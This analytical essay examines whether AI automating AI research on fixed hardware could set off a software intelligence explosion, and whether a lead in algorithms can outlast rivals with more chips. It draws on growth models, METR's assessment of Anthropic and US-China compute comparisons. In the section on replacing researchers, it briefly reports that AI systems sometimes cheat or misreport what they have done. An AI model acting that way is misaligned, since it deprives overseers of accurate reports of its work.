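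The standard models allow for diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice the progress. But in these models, enough researchers can achieve any rate of progress. Trammell finds this implausible. No matter how many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

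He therefore adds a separate input, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows more researchers to work usefully at once. Examples are an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many changes together and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. In his model,

effective research input = the smaller of (research input available, research input the technology can coordinate).

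Suppose a project has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000. Adding another million would not increase its effective research input, but coordinating 200,000 would double it.

This affects the standard account of self-improvement, in which better algorithms provide more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| How fast the technology for dividing work improves | What happens after AI automates research |
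|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input grows | Progress explodes, as in the standard model |
| More slowly than research input, but faster than the technological frontier advances | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

Economists usually try to predict an explosion by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research input has grown. Trammell finds this useful for ruling out an explosion. In his model, self-improvement on fixed hardware won't explode if algorithms have improved more slowly than research input has grown. But faster improvement doesn't guarantee an explosion. He thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so the historical record contains little evidence about what happens when researchers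 are plentiful.

AI developers could not get enough chips to try every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion parameters, even at one bit each, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results.

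He identifies two bottlenecks in more realistic research. The first is serial depth, because each update in a training run starts from the result of the last. More chips can therefore support more runs but can shorten each one only up to a point. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating work, spread out over promising directions and learn from each other's results.

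Coordination may be much easier for AIs than for people. New copies can start with the original's weights and context, and they can read each other's code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. AI researchers also wouldn't leave to found competing companies, and they could become more intelligent as well as more numerous. But Trammell points out that there would still be a limit on how many can work together, and the number of researchers will eventually reach it if it keeps growing fast enough.

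But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He thinks developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than human ones, but today's are much less varied. For now, this could favour a pool of many companies that use different models, if they share their findings.

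Nobody knows how high the limit is. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and the same amount of time to work on it. Researchers could then see at what size extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The fixed time matters because ideas also get harder to find as a project goes on, and in a long experiment researchers could confuse this with the effect of group size.

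His argument shows that some limit exists, but not that any project is near it. If the limit is ten billion AI researchers, it doesn't affect a company with 20 million. If the limit is only 100,000, a leader with 200,000 is at no disadvantage against rivals with a hundred times as many. In that case, the leader would also gain more from a better way to coordinate agents than from more chips. Better coordination is largely a matter of software, so a small project might well discover it first.

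### Which tasks favour the pool?

A pool has the greatest advantage when its machines can work separately and their results are easy to check. Sieving for factors and trying cipher keys are almost ideal tasks for a pool. Searching for proofs or software bugs also suits a pool, as long as its model has some chance of success. A single fast system does better on long chains of reasoning or experiments in which each result determines what to try next. If nobody can check the answers, the better model has the advantage even when the work is easy to divide.

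Most large projects contain both kinds of work, and which side finishes first can depend on how much of the work can be divided. Suppose a leader has a million chips, the pool has 40 million, and the leader's software has only one advantage, which is that it completes sequential steps in half the time. A job requires 1,000 chip-years of divisible work and a sequence of steps that takes the pool 24 hours. The leader needs about 9 hours for the divisible work and 12 for the sequence, or 21 in all. The pool does the divisible work in 13 minutes but needs more than 24 hours in all. If the job has ten times as much divisible work and the same sequence of steps, the leader takes about 100 hours and the pool about 26.

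## Can AI keep improving itself on fixed hardware?

A project that can't get more chips can still gain on a larger pool by improving its software, and AI now does a growing share of that work. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only general direction from people, and by August it did 26%. If AI eventually does all of this work, better software will provide more AI researchers, which can write still better software. If this loop kept speeding up while the hardware stayed the same, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

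### The standard model

Most predictions about the loop come from one equation, which economists first used to study innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is research effort, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how good they are. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which determines how long A takes to double:

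growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β.

The number λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. The number β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each time A doubles, the same researchers need twice as long to double it again.

As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company can hire. Full automation ties E to A, because an AI that needs half as much computation can run as twice as many researchers on the same chips. E is then equal to kA, where k is a constant, and substituting this into the growth rate gives

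growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, because the growth rate then rises as A rises, and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A makes further progress 2^1.01 ≈ 2.01 times as hard, but it also doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^1.40 ≈ 2.64. Progress therefore becomes 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After about 17 months and 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

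Without any acceleration, the same 8.5 doublings would take 38 months, so in this example the loop brings a 360-fold gain in efficiency forward by less than two years. The more dramatic effects come afterwards, but implausibly soon, because the ever-shorter doublings add up to a total of 19 months, at which point A would be infinite. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down here, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

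When r is low, progress slows. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 23% longer than the last, and nine doublings take almost nine years. But software would be about 500 times as efficient by then, so a project whose self-improvement is slowing may still have large gains ahead.

The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, though in practice researchers duplicate some of each other's work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu) assumes that λ is at most 1. Halving both λ and β would leave r at 1.39, but it would also halve the difference between λ and β, which determines the speed of the explosion. Progress would then take 32 months to become ten times as fast.

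The starting pace is uncertain too. The 4.5-month doubling time comes from a period when people did most of the research. If a company suddenly had millions of AI researchers, even the first doubling could be much quicker.

### How large is r?

Past progress provides a way to estimate r. Suppose algorithms and research effort have both grown at steady rates for years. The growth rate E^λ / A^β can stay constant only if λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

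r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E).

If efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r is 1.5.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values at which progress would fade.

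They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which is a rough substitute for the real amount of work. If the number of authors doubled twice but the true effort, including unpublished work at companies, doubled three times, an apparent r of 1.5 would really be 1. If the number of authors grew faster than the useful work, the apparent r would be too low.

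Another weakness is that these estimates use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If software alone could keep up those rates, an AI workforce would grow 100-fold in eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But some of the fall in price came from better hardware, and nobody knows whether r is similar for training and inference efficiency.

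Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning and better tools for the model to use. Including them would raise r.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts the growth assumptions behind arguments like this one. He argues that rapid growth in intelligence is unlikely to last long, because good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear and resources run out. He also questions whether intelligence grows in proportion to inputs such as computing power. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, but playing strength in chess, for example, has improved at a closer to linear rate.

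Computer chips are the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, so by that measure r was about five. This estimate isn't directly comparable with those for AI software, because Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as labour, but it does show that r can be well above 1 in a field where ideas are getting much harder to find. The model already includes this difficulty as β, and Thorstad would need to show that β is larger than λ.

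His point about proportional growth is harder to answer. If better software lets the same chips run more copies, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. But if it makes each AI more capable, the gain in research effort can't be counted so simply. Chan and colleagues assume that research effort still rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". If every tenfold gain in training efficiency instead made researchers better by a fixed amount, E would grow only with the logarithm of A. Any positive β would eventually outweigh that growth, and progress would fade.

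The assumption might also be too cautious. A slightly more capable researcher may have an idea that no number of less capable ones would have, in which case E grows faster than A. Which is closer to the truth probably varies between kinds of research.

### Can researchers make up for a lack of chips?

So far, researchers have been the model's only input. But AI researchers also need chips for experiments, and when hardware is fixed, the supply of chips doesn't grow with the number of researchers.

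How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute. If σ is 1, a company minimising its costs will use ten times as much compute per researcher, so the split of its spending between the two stays the same. If σ is 2, it will use 100 times as much. If σ is 0, it won't change the mix, just as a taxi company won't buy a second car for each driver when cars get cheaper. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

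Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and labour L in the usual formula for this,

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens to research effort F when the number of researchers grows and the chips stay the same, if the two weights are equal:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 10,000 times the researchers |
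|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35× | 3,200× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× |
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 2.00× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

If σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the effort, because each would be waiting for chips. An explosion requires λ to exceed β if σ is above 1, as before, and (1−γ) × λ to exceed β if σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without any AI.

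One estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and labour's share of spending fell. Companies behave this way when compute is a good substitute for people, and the resulting estimate was 2.58.

But a billion FLOP may not produce as much knowledge as it used to. If new ideas have to be tested at close to the size of the best current model, progress depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, and each of these has become more expensive as models have grown. Labour's share of spending fell as experiments became more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that companies couldn't easily replace experiments with people. The estimate of σ in this version of the model was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory,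 but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, more researchers would be useless without more experiments.

The data can't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changes. That makes it hard to learn how companies trade experiments against people, so the estimate of −0.10 deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

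Better algorithms don't remove this bottleneck by themselves. They reduce the compute needed for experiments, but they reduce the compute needed to train the frontier model by the same factor. Developers use the freed compute to train a better model, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers can predict the result of a frontier run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating could in effect keep adding experiments.

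Predicting the loss of large models from small ones is useful but unreliable. Researchers already do it, but in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion from small experiments about how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. An AI that made such a mistake on fixed hardware might waste much of its only large training run before discovering it.

### Gains that came from bigger computers

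Past software progress also happened while training runs were getting bigger. Some improvements, like the Transformer, help more at larger scale, so part of the measured growth in A came from the extra compute. Fixed hardware would not provide that part of the growth, so r would be lower than the estimates suggest.

Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because he believes companies measure their progress against recent methods. Suppose a company invented a technique in 2020 and has increased its training compute a thousandfold since then. If it compares its present methods with those from before 2020, it will count the technique's present benefit, which may be many times the benefit it had when new. But if it compares them with last year's methods, which already included the technique, only the latest year's growth in compute can inflate the result.

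In his invented example, the correction reduces a year's gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Growth rates depend on logarithms, and ln 2.5 is 76% of ln 3.3, so an r of 1.39 would fall to 1.06 and an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91. If his numbers were right, the correction could determine whether there was an explosion. His argument is stronger if companies measure their progress every few months, because compute grows less between measurements.

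His reassurance also applies to companies' internal figures, not necessarily to the published estimates of r, which rely on historical data. Chan and colleagues think the rapid growth of compute over the period those data cover biases r upwards. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most software progress might come from better data rather than new algorithms, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some efficiency estimates by almost a factor of ten. For instance, if the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 were ten times too high, the growth rate would fall by 23%, and so would an r based on it.

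If data matters this much, a project on fixed hardware also needs a growing supply of data. Chan and colleagues expect text from the internet to run short by about 2028, even at the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can make their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. AI research partly works this way too, since an AI can change a training program and check whether the result improves. Each check uses compute, so a shortage of data would become a shortage of compute.

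### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, staff and training compute. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

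The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduces the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

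METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most for r. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions, and it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

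The shift to reasoning models could speed up progress without AI doing any research, but it doesn't explain the further acceleration since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three out of four measures and attributes it mainly to reasoning models, whose scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. Epoch AI dates this speed-up to about April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline period begins, so the baseline already includes most of the shift.

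If METR is right, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on software and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide all the extra progress. Suppose software used to contribute 60 of every 100 units of progress. To double the total to 200, software must now contribute 160, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

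Labour is also only one input to software progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple it. Since they have been using up the easier ideas more quickly, she guesses that the speed-up needed by now is about tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally put it at about twelvefold. A tenfold speed-up here is as if each researcher could think, read and type ten times as fast, rather than as if each had nine assistants.

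Others infer less from a doubling. A METR (2026) post from July guessed that a 3.5-fold gain for researchers would be enough to double the overall pace of research and development. That agrees with a formula that Ryan Greenblatt used in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, where software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

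With compute fixed, the result is 3.5^0.55, or almost exactly 2. In that post, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast. If Cotra's estimate is right, the company went well beyond that level within months.

### How much of the speed-up came from chips?

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but companies also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase this research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, because otherwise they would have had more ideas than they could test.

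Greenblatt's formula shows what follows. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also provides K times as much research compute, progress speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

Labour gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR attributed to AI in this way gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% stays with whatever METR attributed it to. On these numbers, AI and research compute each account for less than half of the total.

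Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from the company's incentives, not from its accounts. Josh You shows in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic could afford a large increase, but its compute spending also covers training and serving customers. If chips were scarce enough that research compute grew more slowly than researchers' productivity, AI deserves more of the credit.

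The disagreement is partly about whether to credit AI with progress that also required more chips. If the extra chips were worth buying only because AI supplied more ideas to test, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. But an estimate of self-improvement on fixed hardware has to exclude the effect of the extra chips. Suppose researchers became twice as productive and research compute also doubled, so progress became twice as fast. Without the extra chips, progress would have been only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast.

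The formula gives more discouraging results for the period after full automation. It corresponds to σ = 1, so r must be multiplied by labour's weight. With a weight of 0.55, an r of 1.39 falls to 0.76 and progress fades. Even the highest central estimate, 1.9, falls to 1.05. The true reduction might be larger, because compute grew faster than the number of researchers over the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers was due to compute.

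Anthropic's doubled pace therefore doesn't measure r, because people still did part of the research and the company was buying chips quickly. It does show that AI can make a large difference to research when hardware is growing. That is necessary for an explosion on fixed hardware, but well short of sufficient.

In a July 2026 policy, Anthropic set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe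 from them was low.

### Can AI replace the researchers?

Speeding up researchers is different from replacing them. Chan and colleagues point out that people still have to step in because AI systems sometimes cheat, misreport what they have done or can't finish a task. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

An AI can save a researcher weeks of programming even if it would never have thought of the experiment. But by Amdahl's law, if people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can become at most ten times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest. In the standard model, the explosion begins only when E depends on A alone, which isn't the case while research still needs people.

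But AI can also be original, as it was when it found the faster algorithm for 3SUM. Chan and colleagues cite one case in which AI systems found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety problem, and another in which they were better at predicting which research ideas would work. Still, the abilities of present systems seem uneven enough that the last tasks to be automated could slow down the rest for some time.

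### What would bring r below 1?

An r of 1.39 needs to fall by only 28% to reach 1. Several of the uncertainties are large enough to do this alone, and smaller ones could do it together. Davidson's illustrative correction for scale lowers r by 24%, slightly too little on its own. Under Greenblatt's kind of formula, any weight on compute above 0.28 would be enough. If experiments and researchers are strict complements, the size of r hardly matters, because no number of AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

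Trammell argues that only so many researchers can usefully work at once. If so, λ falls towards zero once a project passes that number.

The wait for training runs to finish could matter sooner. A frontier training run can take three months or more, but in Chan and colleagues' example the third doubling of efficiency takes less than that, and after 17 months a doubling takes about two weeks. Developers would have to keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one each time, or use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Shortening the runs means giving up some of the capability a full-length run would provide.

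The present estimates of r could also be too low, since better post-training, more capable researchers and more informative small experiments could all raise it. Companies could narrow the range of estimates considerably by publishing data they probably already have. Davidson asks for figures corrected for scale. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI researchers, because that would show how much weight to give compute.

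Even if r starts well above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as algorithms approach the limits set by mathematics and physics. How much progress speeds up before then depends on how much algorithms can still improve. With λ − β at 0.39, a tenfold improvement in efficiency makes progress only 2.5 times as fast, and a thousandfold improvement makes it 15 times as fast. If today's algorithms are within a factor of ten of the best possible, self-improvement on fixed hardware could end within a year without progress ever speeding up enough to look much like an explosion.

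## Would a head start survive against a rival with more hardware?

Rivals can also use AI for AI research, and those with more chips can run more AI researchers. The leader's head start in algorithms therefore has to be large enough to offset their extra hardware at first, and it has to last while both sides keep improving.

To compare a lead in time with a lead in hardware, suppose the best algorithms become g times as efficient each year. A project that is t years ahead gets gᵗ times as much out of each chip as its rivals do. It is level with rivals who have H times its hardware when gᵗ = H, or

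t = ln H / ln g.

The table shows how many months' lead this requires at four of the growth rates that researchers have estimated for language models:

| Rivals' hardware advantage | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 24 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 40× | 40 | 25 | 16 | 11 |
| 500× | 68 | 42 | 27 | 18 |

The United States has about nine times as much hardware as China. The rest of the world has about 40 times as much as the owner of Colossus 2 and about 500 times as much as the owner of a site like Horinger. The two lower growth rates are for improvements in the best algorithms, while the two higher ones are for rivals catching up and apply only if those rivals still use wasteful methods. Against competent rivals with nine times the hardware, a leader should expect to need a head start of 15 to 24 months.

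### Two developers improving at once

These figures compare the two sides at a single moment. The model of self-improvement that Chan and colleagues use can show what happens next. They apply it to one developer, but it extends easily to two if neither learns anything from the other. Each developer's research effort is proportional to the number of AI researchers it can run, and so to A × C. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

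C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Hardware has the power λ, but algorithms have only λ − β. Better algorithms supply more researchers, just as more chips do, but a developer that has them has already found the easier improvements. The leader, with A₁ and C₁, improves faster than its rival only if

C₁^λ × A₁^(λ−β) > C₂^λ × A₂^(λ−β).

When λ is larger than β, this is the same as

A₁ / A₂ > (C₂ / C₁)^(r/(r−1)),

where r is λ/β, the returns to research effort. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the power is 1.40/0.39, or about 3.6. Against nine times the hardware, the leader's algorithms have to be about 2,700 times as efficient as the rival's. A ratio just above nine puts the leader ahead at the start, but the rival then improves faster and overtakes it. At sixfold a year, a 2,700-fold advantage is a lead of 4.4 years.

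The required lead depends heavily on r. This table uses the same formula with the lowest and highest central estimates of r as well:

| Rival's hardware advantage | r = 1.2 | r = 1.39 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 64× | 12× | 4× |
| 3.5× | 1,800× | 90× | 14× |
| 9× | 530,000× | 2,700× | 100× |
| 40× | 4 billion× | 560,000× | 2,400× |

If r is below 1, no head start is enough. Progress slows as algorithms improve, so a leader with fewer chips improves more slowly than its rival, both because its algorithms are already better and because it has less hardware.

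A leader that falls short of the threshold can still stay ahead for a while. Suppose its algorithms are 90 times as efficient as the rival's and the rival has nine times its hardware, so the leader starts with ten times the rival's effective compute. If the rival's first doubling takes 4.5 months, it catches up after about a year. By then the rival's algorithms have improved 16-fold and the leader's by only 65%. If λ = 0.7 and β = 1, so that r = 0.7, catching up takes about 22 months. A low r rules out a permanent lead, but it can make a temporary one last longer because it also slows the rival's progress.

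A developer could also gain a head start by automating research sooner. Suppose two developers begin with equally good algorithms, and the second has nine times the hardware but still relies on human researchers, who double its efficiency every 4.5 months. If the first developer's initial doubling after automation also takes 4.5 months, it overtakes the second in effective compute after about 16 months. It crosses the threshold for staying ahead after almost 19 months, but by then efficiency in the model is about to become infinite, so the model should not be trusted at that point. If automation cuts the first doubling to one month, the first developer overtakes the second after 2.7 months and crosses the threshold after 4.1 months.

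A lead of a few months could be enough to stay ahead of a rival with more hardware if full automation makes research several times faster almost at once. It probably isn't enough if automation comes gradually, as it has so far at Anthropic, because the rival will have automated much of its own research before the leader gets far ahead.

### What if the rival can't use all its chips?

The thresholds may exaggerate the pool's advantage. They rely on a suspiciously high λ of 1.40, which means that nine times the hardware makes research 22 times as fast. If only a limited number of researchers can usefully work together, as Trammell argues, some of the pool's chips also add nothing to its research. With r at 1.39, if the pool has nine times the leader's hardware but can use only three times the leader's hardware, the leader needs a 52-fold lead instead of a 2,700-fold one.

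The limit also applies to the leader, since better algorithms help partly by supplying more researchers. If both sides reach it, extra hardware no longer matters. Even then, the improvements the leader still has to find are harder, so it extends its lead only if it can coordinate more researchers than its rival.

The need for experiments strengthens the pool's position. If research depends on chips as much as Greenblatt's formula implies, r falls from 1.39 to 0.76, and no head start is enough.

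### The United States and China

The United States leads China in both algorithms and hardware, so their rivalry doesn't test whether a lead in one can beat a lead in the other, but it does allow a comparison of what the two leads are worth. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), gives a ratio of about seven and says American labs lead by six to nine months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a ratio of ten.

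Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the hardware ratio at nine and considers this advantage more valuable than a few months' lead in research. Converting time to hardware supports that view. At sixfold a year, a lead of six to nine months equals a factor of 2.4 to 3.8 in hardware, which is less than any of the hardware ratios. The lead in algorithms alone is probably smaller, because having more chips is part of the reason American models are ahead.

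Parrack argues that compute speeds up research because a lab can run more AI researchers and more experiments. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That speedup is close to the square root of 3.5 and far below the 5.8 that λ = 1.40 would give. An American lab could therefore use some of its lead for safety and security work and still match Chinese research with part of its compute.

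More compute also lets a country deploy more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China spends half of its unit on research, one American lab could match that with half a unit. That would leave 8.5 units for deployment, 17 times what China has left. If four American labs each spent half a unit on research, seven units would remain, 14 times China's half unit.

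Parrack considers three objections to relying on the compute advantage. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. This would matter because American hardware belongs to several competing companies, so a ninefold national advantage could shrink to near parity for each American lab. If the largest company owned a fifth of the American total (an invented share), it would have 1.8 units of compute to a pooled Chinese project's one, and a company with a tenth would have 0.9. China would lose something by training across distant sites.

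The next objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an argument that chip policy could move the American hardware advantage between 30-fold and 1.7-fold. At 1.7-fold, less than four months of algorithmic progress at sixfold a year would make up the difference. China would find it hard to close the gap with its own chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that only the Dutch company ASML has made the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. AI Futures Project expects China's main chipmaker, SMIC, to remain behind in 2027 and 2028, and China to keep smuggling some chips. Access to chips is also the main difference between two scenarios for 2028 from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. China catches up in the scenario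 where American policymakers leave loopholes in the export controls open.

The last objection is that the United States might accidentally let China pull ahead. If China got six months ahead but American research were 1.9 times as fast, the United States would gain 0.9 months on China every month and catch up in about seven months. In the two-developer model, a Chinese lab with r = 1.39 would need a 90-fold lead to stay ahead of an American lab with 3.5 times its compute, but six months of progress at the present pace would give it only a 2.4-fold lead. The mistake would be much harder to correct if it happened just as research became fully automated and progress sped up.

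### How quickly do rivals catch up?

The two-developer model also assumes, unrealistically, that nothing leaks. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give some idea of how long a lead lasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the best of them three months behind the best closed models. In May 2026, it found that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026.

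*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's open R1 reached them 4.3 months later. By this method, the lag in 2026 is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train for. The private figure is probably closer to the real difference in ability, but it may be a little too high because people who test open models privately often rent them from outside providers, which sometimes run them badly.

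At the present pace of sixfold improvement a year, a ten-month lead gives a 4.5-fold advantage. If rivals are never more than ten months behind, the leader can't build a larger advantage at this pace, and it would need twice as much just to match a rival with nine times the hardware.

A rival may lag only briefly because it copies the leader, makes the same discoveries itself, or uses more hardware to make up for worse algorithms. More hardware doesn't seem to explain the short lag of Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 150 for GPT-5, which was less than six months older. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

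tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese AI capabilities into those that depend on China's own compute, talent and data and those that come from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They want to know how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. If China depends heavily on copying, it would slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect this because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If China's progress is mostly its own, the gap would close.

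Theft could also end a lead suddenly. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or the methods used to build it, and notes that American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

When efficiency improves sixfold a year, a four-month lag gives the leader an advantage of only 1.8 times. If efficiency doubled every month, the same lag would give an advantage of 16 times, enough to beat a rival with nine times the hardware. It is harder to predict whether the lag would stay at four months. Human spies and engineers would work no faster than before, and fewer people would know anything worth stealing if AIs did the research, which would help preserve the lag. But rivals would have AIs of their own, and copying is usually easier than inventing. If AI speeds up inventing and copying equally, the lag in months shrinks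 and the leader's advantage stays about the same.

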